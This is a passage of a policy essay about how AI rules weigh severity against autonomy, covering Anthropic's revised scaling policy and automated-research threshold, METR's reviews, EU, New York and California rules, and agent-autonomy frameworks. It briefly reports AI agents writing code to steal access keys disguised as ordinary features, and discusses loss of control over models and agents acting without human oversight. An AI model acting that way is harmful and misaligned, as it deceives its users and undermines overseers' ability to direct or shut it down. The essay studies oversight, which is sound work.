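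The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do. The second set consists of stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

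Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their safety before it continues development. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, which is also when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most.

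OpenAI's framework already allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's approach also depended partly on what others adopted, so Anthropic's change brought it closer to usual industry practice. The argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but an unconditional promise was useful because outsiders could check it without knowing what competitors were doing. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping its word and falling behind.

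### A threshold at twice the speed

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much judgement these policies require. Anthropic considers it met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two parts:

- The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate.
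- It must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.

The earlier rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At twice that rate, the improvement in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Doubling the rate also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research may not produce twice as much progress.

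In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the condition further, to exclude cases where AI mainly makes up for a slowdown with another cause. Suppose a laboratory normally makes 100 units of progress a year. A chip shortage would cut that to 50, but AI tools raise it to 110. The tools have more than doubled the laboratory's progress, but Anthropic does not count this because the total is only 10% above normal, and the trend might simply continue rather than accelerate. The exclusion fits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. But the laboratory would depend on AI for more than half its progress, and people might struggle to check that much of its work.

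In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research substantially but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less confident in a private version. There, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, the independent evaluator, calculated from one of the report's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

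The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration it found to AI. METR's headline estimate was a doubling, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without naming a benchmark, so whoever chooses the benchmark can decide whether the company has met the threshold.

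METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR called the company's "early warning threshold".

Anthropic changed its position within days. In an amended S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports Anthropic's explanation that it based the announcement on the models it expected to build and how fast its work as a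 whole was advancing, not on the performance of its existing models. Zinner points out that the assessment and the announcement can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

Relying on expectations was the cautious choice, because waiting for proof could have meant acting too late. It also left much to the company's judgment, since different managers could have expected slower progress from the same evidence and announced nothing. Anthropic may have had a stronger reason to be frank in the filing than in a voluntary policy, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a share offering.

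Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. At this level, the company plans to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its internal attempts to break its safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. The stricter measures recommended for the industry, such as security that could withstand very capable state attackers, are not binding.

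Anthropic then went further than its policy required. On 30 November, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted to slow down and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The threshold measures research inside the company, which a pause in releases does not by itself slow. The pause is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it without changing its policy.

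### Who judges the result

Each of these companies writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then report that decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

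The people who make this decision have a lot to lose from a strict answer. A weapons developer under MIL-STD-882E also proposes its own category, but a safety group on the buyer's side has to approve it. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is outside review, which is required only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. This is another conjunctive rule, and company employees decide whether each condition is met. Since the November decision relied on future models, Anthropic could argue that it doesn't have a highly capable model yet.

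The trust can also ask for a review. Mowshowitz noted that it had not asked for one on the August report and thought it should next time. Anthropic still let METR examine parts of that report and now works with evaluators inside the company, which is more scrutiny than its policy requires.

METR's reviews have made a difference. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. But Anthropic controlled how much the public could learn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),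 removing most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, especially for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's conclusion.

Test results can understate what a model can do, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. When a model gets nearly everything right, the test also can't show how far past the threshold it is. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this had happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

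The companies have a reasonable case for changing their thresholds as they learn. Anthropic wrote its first policy for models that did not exist yet. It later found that fixed tests could miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. Some revisions only removed ambiguity. An early 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, so Anthropic specified that it meant faster progress.

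Only some of Anthropic's policy revisions favour the company. Since 2023 it has added thresholds for weapons and research, started publishing regular risk reports, and given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. But it has also removed general autonomy as a trigger, dropped the number of deaths from its definition of a catastrophe, and withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause. Although outsiders can easily find these changes in the changelog, they mostly can't see the evidence behind them, so they have trouble telling whether a threshold changed because it was badly drawn or because it had become burdensome.

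### Loss of control in the EU code

The European Union gives an outside authority more influence over these choices. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

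Companies that follow this chapter must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither this definition nor the act's general definition of systemic risk sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The act's definition refers to significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety or society that can spread widely.

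The code treats autonomy as one possible source of systemic risk. When a company analyses the danger of cyberattacks, for example, it must consider the model's ability to operate alone. But a model that needs close human direction can still pose a systemic risk, and supervision might reduce that risk without exempting the model from the rule.

Companies still define their own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable and why. But they must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and they must use independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find qualified evaluators. A company that raises one of its tiers has to record the reason, and the AI Office can ask for the evidence. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide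 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

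## When does human involvement take a decision outside the law?

Frontier AI laws deal with harms on the scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars. Laws on automated decisions also test both severity and autonomy, but they are older and apply at much lower stakes. The best-known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. "Solely" sets the autonomy threshold, and the effects set the severity threshold. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

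Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

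A company can involve a person before the decision and avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, or it can let the machine decide and offer human review afterwards to anyone who objects. The rest of the GDPR applies either way, but involving a person beforehand brings fewer duties, so companies have a reason to claim that a person made the decision.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors it used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers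 made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody could give OQ the explanation that Article 22 is meant to secure, because the lender didn't know SCHUFA's formula.

The court held that Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the effects, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court warned that a narrower reading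 would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

The ruling closed a gap that opened when two companies split one decision between them. A scoring agency can no longer avoid Article 22 just because someone at a bank formally makes the final decision. Whether the article applies depends on how the bank uses the score in practice.

The court did not define how much reliance counts as strong. It took its account of lenders' behaviour from the German court (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose Bank A refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and Bank B refuses 60. An agency's score is probably a decision when it goes to Bank A, but perhaps not when the same score goes to Bank B, and the agency may not know either bank's refusal rate.

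Bank A's figure doesn't prove that its staff follow the score blindly, either. People with low scores often have missed payments or heavy debts, so a careful loan officer who never saw the score might refuse most of them too. A better test would be to look at applicants whose score conflicts with the rest of their file and see whether the bank follows the score or the file.

The ruling also concerned a score that passed from one company to another. Much of the court's reasoning seems to apply to a bank that calculates its own scores and has an employee approve the results, but the court didn't have to decide that case. The court also did not ban credit scoring. According to Michalsons, it sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring. The GDPR may also change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a proposal to amend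 it still had to go through the legislative process.

### The exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies less on whether a person makes the final decision. It presumes that a system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Freshfields explains that human involvement can't by itself prevent this classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, so an employer that has a recruiter check a program's rankings is meeting one of the act's requirements and is still bound by the others.

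The second test comes in through an exemption. A provider, usually the developer, can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out four conditions, any one of which can support an exemption. The examples here are illustrations:

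- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting job applications to a single format.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is a program that flags an examiner whose marks have suddenly dropped.
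- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating documents before a caseworker reads them.

According to Freshfields, human involvement at this stage may support an argument that the system has only a limited or preparatory role. So a provider can't exempt a ranking program by pointing to the recruiter's involvement, but it might exempt a translation program partly because the caseworker does all of the assessment.

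Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the exemption does not cover profiling, which in EU law means automatically evaluating aspects of someone's life, such as their work performance, finances or health. A program that scores job applicants does this, so it stays high-risk no matter how carefully a recruiter reads its output. This makes the exemption hard to abuse in hiring and lending. The profiling rule offers less protection in critical infrastructure, where a program that recommends settings for a power grid may not evaluate anybody. Its provider could try to claim the exemption by describing the recommendations as preparatory, even though a mistake could cut off a city's electricity.

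A provider might also try to divide a system into harmless-looking parts and describe each one as preparatory. One program could extract applicants' work histories, a second could compare them with the job description, and a third could draft a shortlist. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the guidelines would treat these as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The same principle covers AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

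The classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tries to stop providers from exploiting this. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the product's examples or marketing promote them. For example, the provider of a "general document assistant" can't rely on such an exclusion if a brochure shows the product ranking CVs. A customer that gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties.

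The provider still makes the first assessment. Barnes & Thornburg says the provider must publish a self-assessment explaining why the exemption applies and include it when registering the system. Authorities can penalise a wrong classification. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that amendments adopted in June 2026 included changes to registration, so Barnes & Thornburg's description may be partly out of date.

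The same amendments delayed the high-risk rules. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in products that already need outside safety assessments, such as some medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

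The Commission was due to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026 but did not release a draft until May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that this lateness helped to speed the postponement through. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), but does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act. The Commission can add or change exemption conditions, which would let it respond if providers misuse them. There is no enforcement record yet.

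### New York's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets its severity threshold by subject, so it applies only to employment decisions.

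The audit compares how different groups fare. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the figure, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

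The law's autonomy test looks broad because it includes tools that only "assist". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed it to three situations. An employer must:

- rely only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking, with no other factors considered
- give the output more weight than any other single criterion
- use the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions

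The law covers a tool that screens people out at an early stage, even if a person makes the final choice. But Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that the proposed rule defined the tools too narrowly. It argued that the city council had meant to cover all tools that substantially assist human judgment.

The test on weight produces odd results. If an employer gives the score and an interview 50% each, the score doesn't outweigh the interview, so this part of the test doesn't cover it. If the employer gives the score 20% and eight other criteria 10% each, the test does cover it, even though the score matters much less.

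A tool can also have more influence than its official weight suggests. Suppose an employer gives each candidate a mark out of 10 from the tool and another from an interview, weighted 40% and 60%. If interviewers give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8, the interview changes a candidate's total by at most 0.6 points. If the tool's marks run from 1 to 10, they can change it by up to 3.6. The tool then decides most of the ranking, even though the interview has the larger weight. An employer could create this situation unintentionally, since interviewers are often reluctant to give low marks.

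### What the missing audits mean

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how visible the law's effects were a few months after it took effect. They had 155 Cornell University students look up 391 employers as if applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything missed. They found 18 employers with audit reports (about 5%) and 13 with notices to candidates (about 3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

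These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. If no audit was found, the employer might not use a hiring tool, or might use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. It might also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or have decided to keep a bad result private. A notice might be missing because employers may send notices to candidates by post or email. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count compliant employers but not noncompliant ones.

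Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some of them may well have been right, and the 26 are a small, self-selected group. Another employer said it had changed its practice and stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. One employer published an audit but attached a long disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its tool.

The sample was not typical of the city either. It consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also drew it from a list that included employers already known to have published audits, which could have inflated the measured rate.

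Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short of that mark. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This is stronger evidence of avoidance than the missing audits, but it is evidence that employers broke the law after accepting that it applied, not that they exploited its definition to avoid coverage.

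Employers had a financial reason not to publish their results. The law's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs.

Later evidence supports this. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software only stores and organises applications, and not every company hires in New York, so the gap isn't a rate of violation. But it makes it hard to believe that the published audits cover most of the tools in use.

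In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

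That comparison covers only employers that had published something, so it doesn't show how many others wrongly decided that the law didn't apply. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Those could help, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use a tool can see whether the job interview really outweighs the score.

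Wright and colleagues recommend changing the law to cover any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would resemble the AI Act's approach, which starts with the system's purpose. It would also require audits of some tools that barely affect decisions and remove the reward for employers that genuinely rely less on such systems.

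### What California expects of a reviewer

California also considered rules that would have covered tools used by careful reviewers. National Law Review's *California’s Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* reports that a 2023 proposal included any system that facilitated a human decision "in whole or in part". By March 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency's draft (2024) covered a tool whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, which is close to the EU court's phrase "draws strongly". The final regulations, which the agency's board approved in July 2025, apply only if the business makes the decision without human involvement.

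In exchange, the agency defined human involvement in more detail than the other laws do, with its three requirements of knowledge, analysis and authority.

A recruiter who sees that an applicant scored 62 would need to know whether the score estimates how well the person would do the job or only how closely they resemble people the company hired before. She would also need to look at the application, so a screen that shows only scores wouldn't be enough. And if company policy forbids her from advancing anyone below 70, she lacks the authority to change the result, however well she understands it.

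A business must satisfy all three requirements to be exempt. In New York, an employer might avoid the law by changing one number in a formula, while in California it would have to train its reviewers, give them the files and let them disagree with the program. California's exemption is therefore harder to exploit, and a company that meets the requirements in good faith has probably improved its decisions.

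The definition still leaves room for dispute because it sets no minimum time per case and no share of decisions that a reviewer should change. A recruiter who handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to reject someone who lacks a required licence, but it is hardly enough to compare a ten-year career with a score. The definition also covers the reviewer's position and actions but not how often they catch mistakes, which researchers have to measure by experiment.

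The table applies the four laws to a company that uses a program to score job applicants. "Covered" means that the law's duties or restrictions apply, not that the company is banned from using the program.

| What happens to the score | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act (from December 2027) | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program rejects low scorers by itself | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
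| A recruiter approves every result without reading the files | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trained recruiter reads each file, can overrule the score and gives it the same weight as an interview | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The same recruiter, but the score has the most weight | Depends on how strongly she relies on it | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

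Only an insider could reliably tell which row a company belongs in. In California, as in New York, the duty to notify applicants disappears if the company decides it is exempt. A rejected applicant who never hears about the program has little reason to complain, so the regulator may never learn that there was a recruiter whose role it could question. Wright and colleagues expected null compliance under other laws that rely on transparency but leave this much to the user's discretion, and California's regulations fit that description.

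## How do rules for AI agents weigh risk against independence?

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one job, and some are far riskier than others. An agent organising a conference, for example, might read the staff calendar, draft an invitation, email it to 2,000 people and pay a hotel a $40,000 deposit. If a rule grades the agent by its riskiest action, the company needs the same safeguards for reading the calendar as for paying the hotel. If the rule uses the average risk of all its actions, the payment barely affects the grade because hundreds of other steps are harmless.

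An agent's independence is also hard to predict. Its user can often choose whether it asks for approval before every action, some actions or none, and can change that setting partway through a job. Adding a tool also changes how severe the harm could be, since an agent that could only draft emails may then be able to send them. A regulator that classifies the product only once, when it goes on sale, will miss both kinds of change.

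### Singapore's framework

Singapore published a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they build or buy them. The government updated the text on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

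Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The first part deals mostly with severity. An organisation chooses suitable tasks for its agents, then limits their autonomy and their access to tools and data. The second part deals with oversight. The organisation sets checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's next action, particularly if it is high-stakes or irreversible.

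A company might give the conference agent a payment card with a $500 limit and require a manager's approval for anything larger. The agent could read calendars without supervision, but it couldn't pay the hotel by itself. The approval step works only if the manager reads the request, whereas the card limit works even if the manager is careless, because the bank refuses the payment.

This is close to a graded matrix that applies to actions instead of whole systems. Its weakness is that each organisation decides which actions are significant enough for a checkpoint. A list of tools, such as "all payments", is fairly easy to check, but an instruction to ask before "consequential" actions relies on the agent's judgement of what is consequential, which may be poor.

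In the EU, by contrast, an approval step would not by itself take agents out of the high-risk category under the Commission's draft guidelines.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by what is left for its user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and asks the agent for help | Controls everything throughout |
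| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the agent | Can edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action | Can approve or reject |
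| 5 | Observer | Reads the agent's activity logs | Has only an emergency off-switch |

The table is more precise than the usual terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". At level 4, for example, a human is in the loop for the actions that need approval and may have no part in the rest. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme by other researchers for companies that build their own agents, already uses the levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones.

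Agents at levels 4 and 5 can pose similar risks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to do the same. A safety policy that tests whether a model can finish the task unaided would nevertheless treat the two differently. The researchers also ask how developers can keep users from approving requests without checking them, but leave the question open.

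"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit its agent with evidence that it does not exceed a certain level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own tests, then certify a maximum level for that combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate, so a developer might have to renew it after giving a certified agent access to a new database. This would catch changes that a one-time classification misses, but developers who update their agents every week might spend a lot of time on renewals. The certificate would also have to cover the most independent setting that a user can select. Otherwise a company could certify a cautious setting that its customers can switch off.

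To find the level, testers would first run the agent with no help. If its success rate was too low, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer involvement, until it passed. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An agent that scores 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice would be at level 3. But a better model in the same product might score 85% alone and be at level 5, even if its developer gave it no more freedom. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on its ability, though the researchers want to separate autonomy from ability. The test could also give a low level to an error-prone agent whose owner leaves it running unattended.

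### A profile with four parts

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a single level leaves out too much. They describe an agent by four properties:

- autonomy, from A.0 (it can act only as its principal, the person or group in charge, dictates) to A.5 (it performs all tasks without oversight)
- efficacy, meaning how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters
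- goal complexity, from following one simple goal to generating its own goals
- generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can handle

Efficacy is the closest of the four to severity. The researchers grade it with a matrix in which "mediated" means the agent affects the outside world only through people.

| What the agent can change | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
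|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it only observes | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| A little | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| A substantial amount | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Nearly everything | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

An AI financial adviser that recommends trades is in a mediated environment, because a customer decides whether to make them. The same model would have greater efficacy if it could make million-dollar trades itself. This distinction is useful for rules on agents because it ties the severity of harm to the tools and environment a company provides, as well as to the model.

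The matrix has some gaps. When the conference agent pays the hotel, no person carries out the payment and the agent touches no physical object, so the action is strictly neither mediated nor physical. The same is true of much of what today's agents do, such as deleting files and sending money. Reading is also a difficult case, because an agent that only observes gets E.0 even if it is observing patients' medical records.

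The matrix also counts a human intermediary twice. System A, the imaginary program from the first section, recommends settings for a chemical plant, and an engineer enters them. The engineer's involvement lowers the program's autonomy and also moves it from the physical column to the mediated one. A regulator who required high scores on both measures would credit the company twice for the same engineer, who might just be copying numbers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic that needs more work, and suggest that it could include speed, scale and reversibility.

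Their one firm conclusion from combining the properties is that full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned. Other researchers go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

### What Anthropic measured

Rules that grade agents by risk and autonomy need a way to measure both. The largest public attempt is Anthropic's February 2026 study, in which Claude scored agents' actions from 1 to 10 on each. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who use its models through its public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic published average scores for some groups of similar calls.

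| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

A rule that requires meeting both of the first section's thresholds, 7 for severity and 6 for autonomy, would cover none of these groups, not even the theft of access keys. But group averages aren't a sound basis for a threshold, because they can hide high-risk calls. If 99 calls score 1 for risk and one scores 10, the average is 1.09. Anthropic also warns that the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one, because it gave Claude no strict criteria for each number.

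About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

Someone drafting rules would want to know how many actions were both irreversible and unsupervised, but the headline figures don't show this. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8% of actions, appeared irreversible, and anywhere from none to all of them could have lacked human involvement. If irreversible calls were supervised as often as the rest, roughly 2,200 had no human involved. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

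People were less involved in harder work. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic gives two likely reasons. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, aren't necessarily dangerous, but a regulator would hope to see more supervision of a search for security flaws than of a one-line edit.

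The study has other limits that bear on its use in rules:

- It covers one company's models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.
- It examines each call in isolation, so it can miss a harm spread over many small actions.
- Long jobs with many calls carry more weight than short ones, so the percentages describe actions and not agents.
- An Anthropic model did the scoring, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data.
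- Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions, such as the cryptocurrency trades, were real.

A regulator's own study would also have gaps. A model provider can see the calls to its model but not what happens in the customer's office, and the customer can't see other companies' agents.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code limits its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Checking only whether the user had switched on automatic approval would miss this form of oversight. However, it depends on the model detecting when it needs help, and Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

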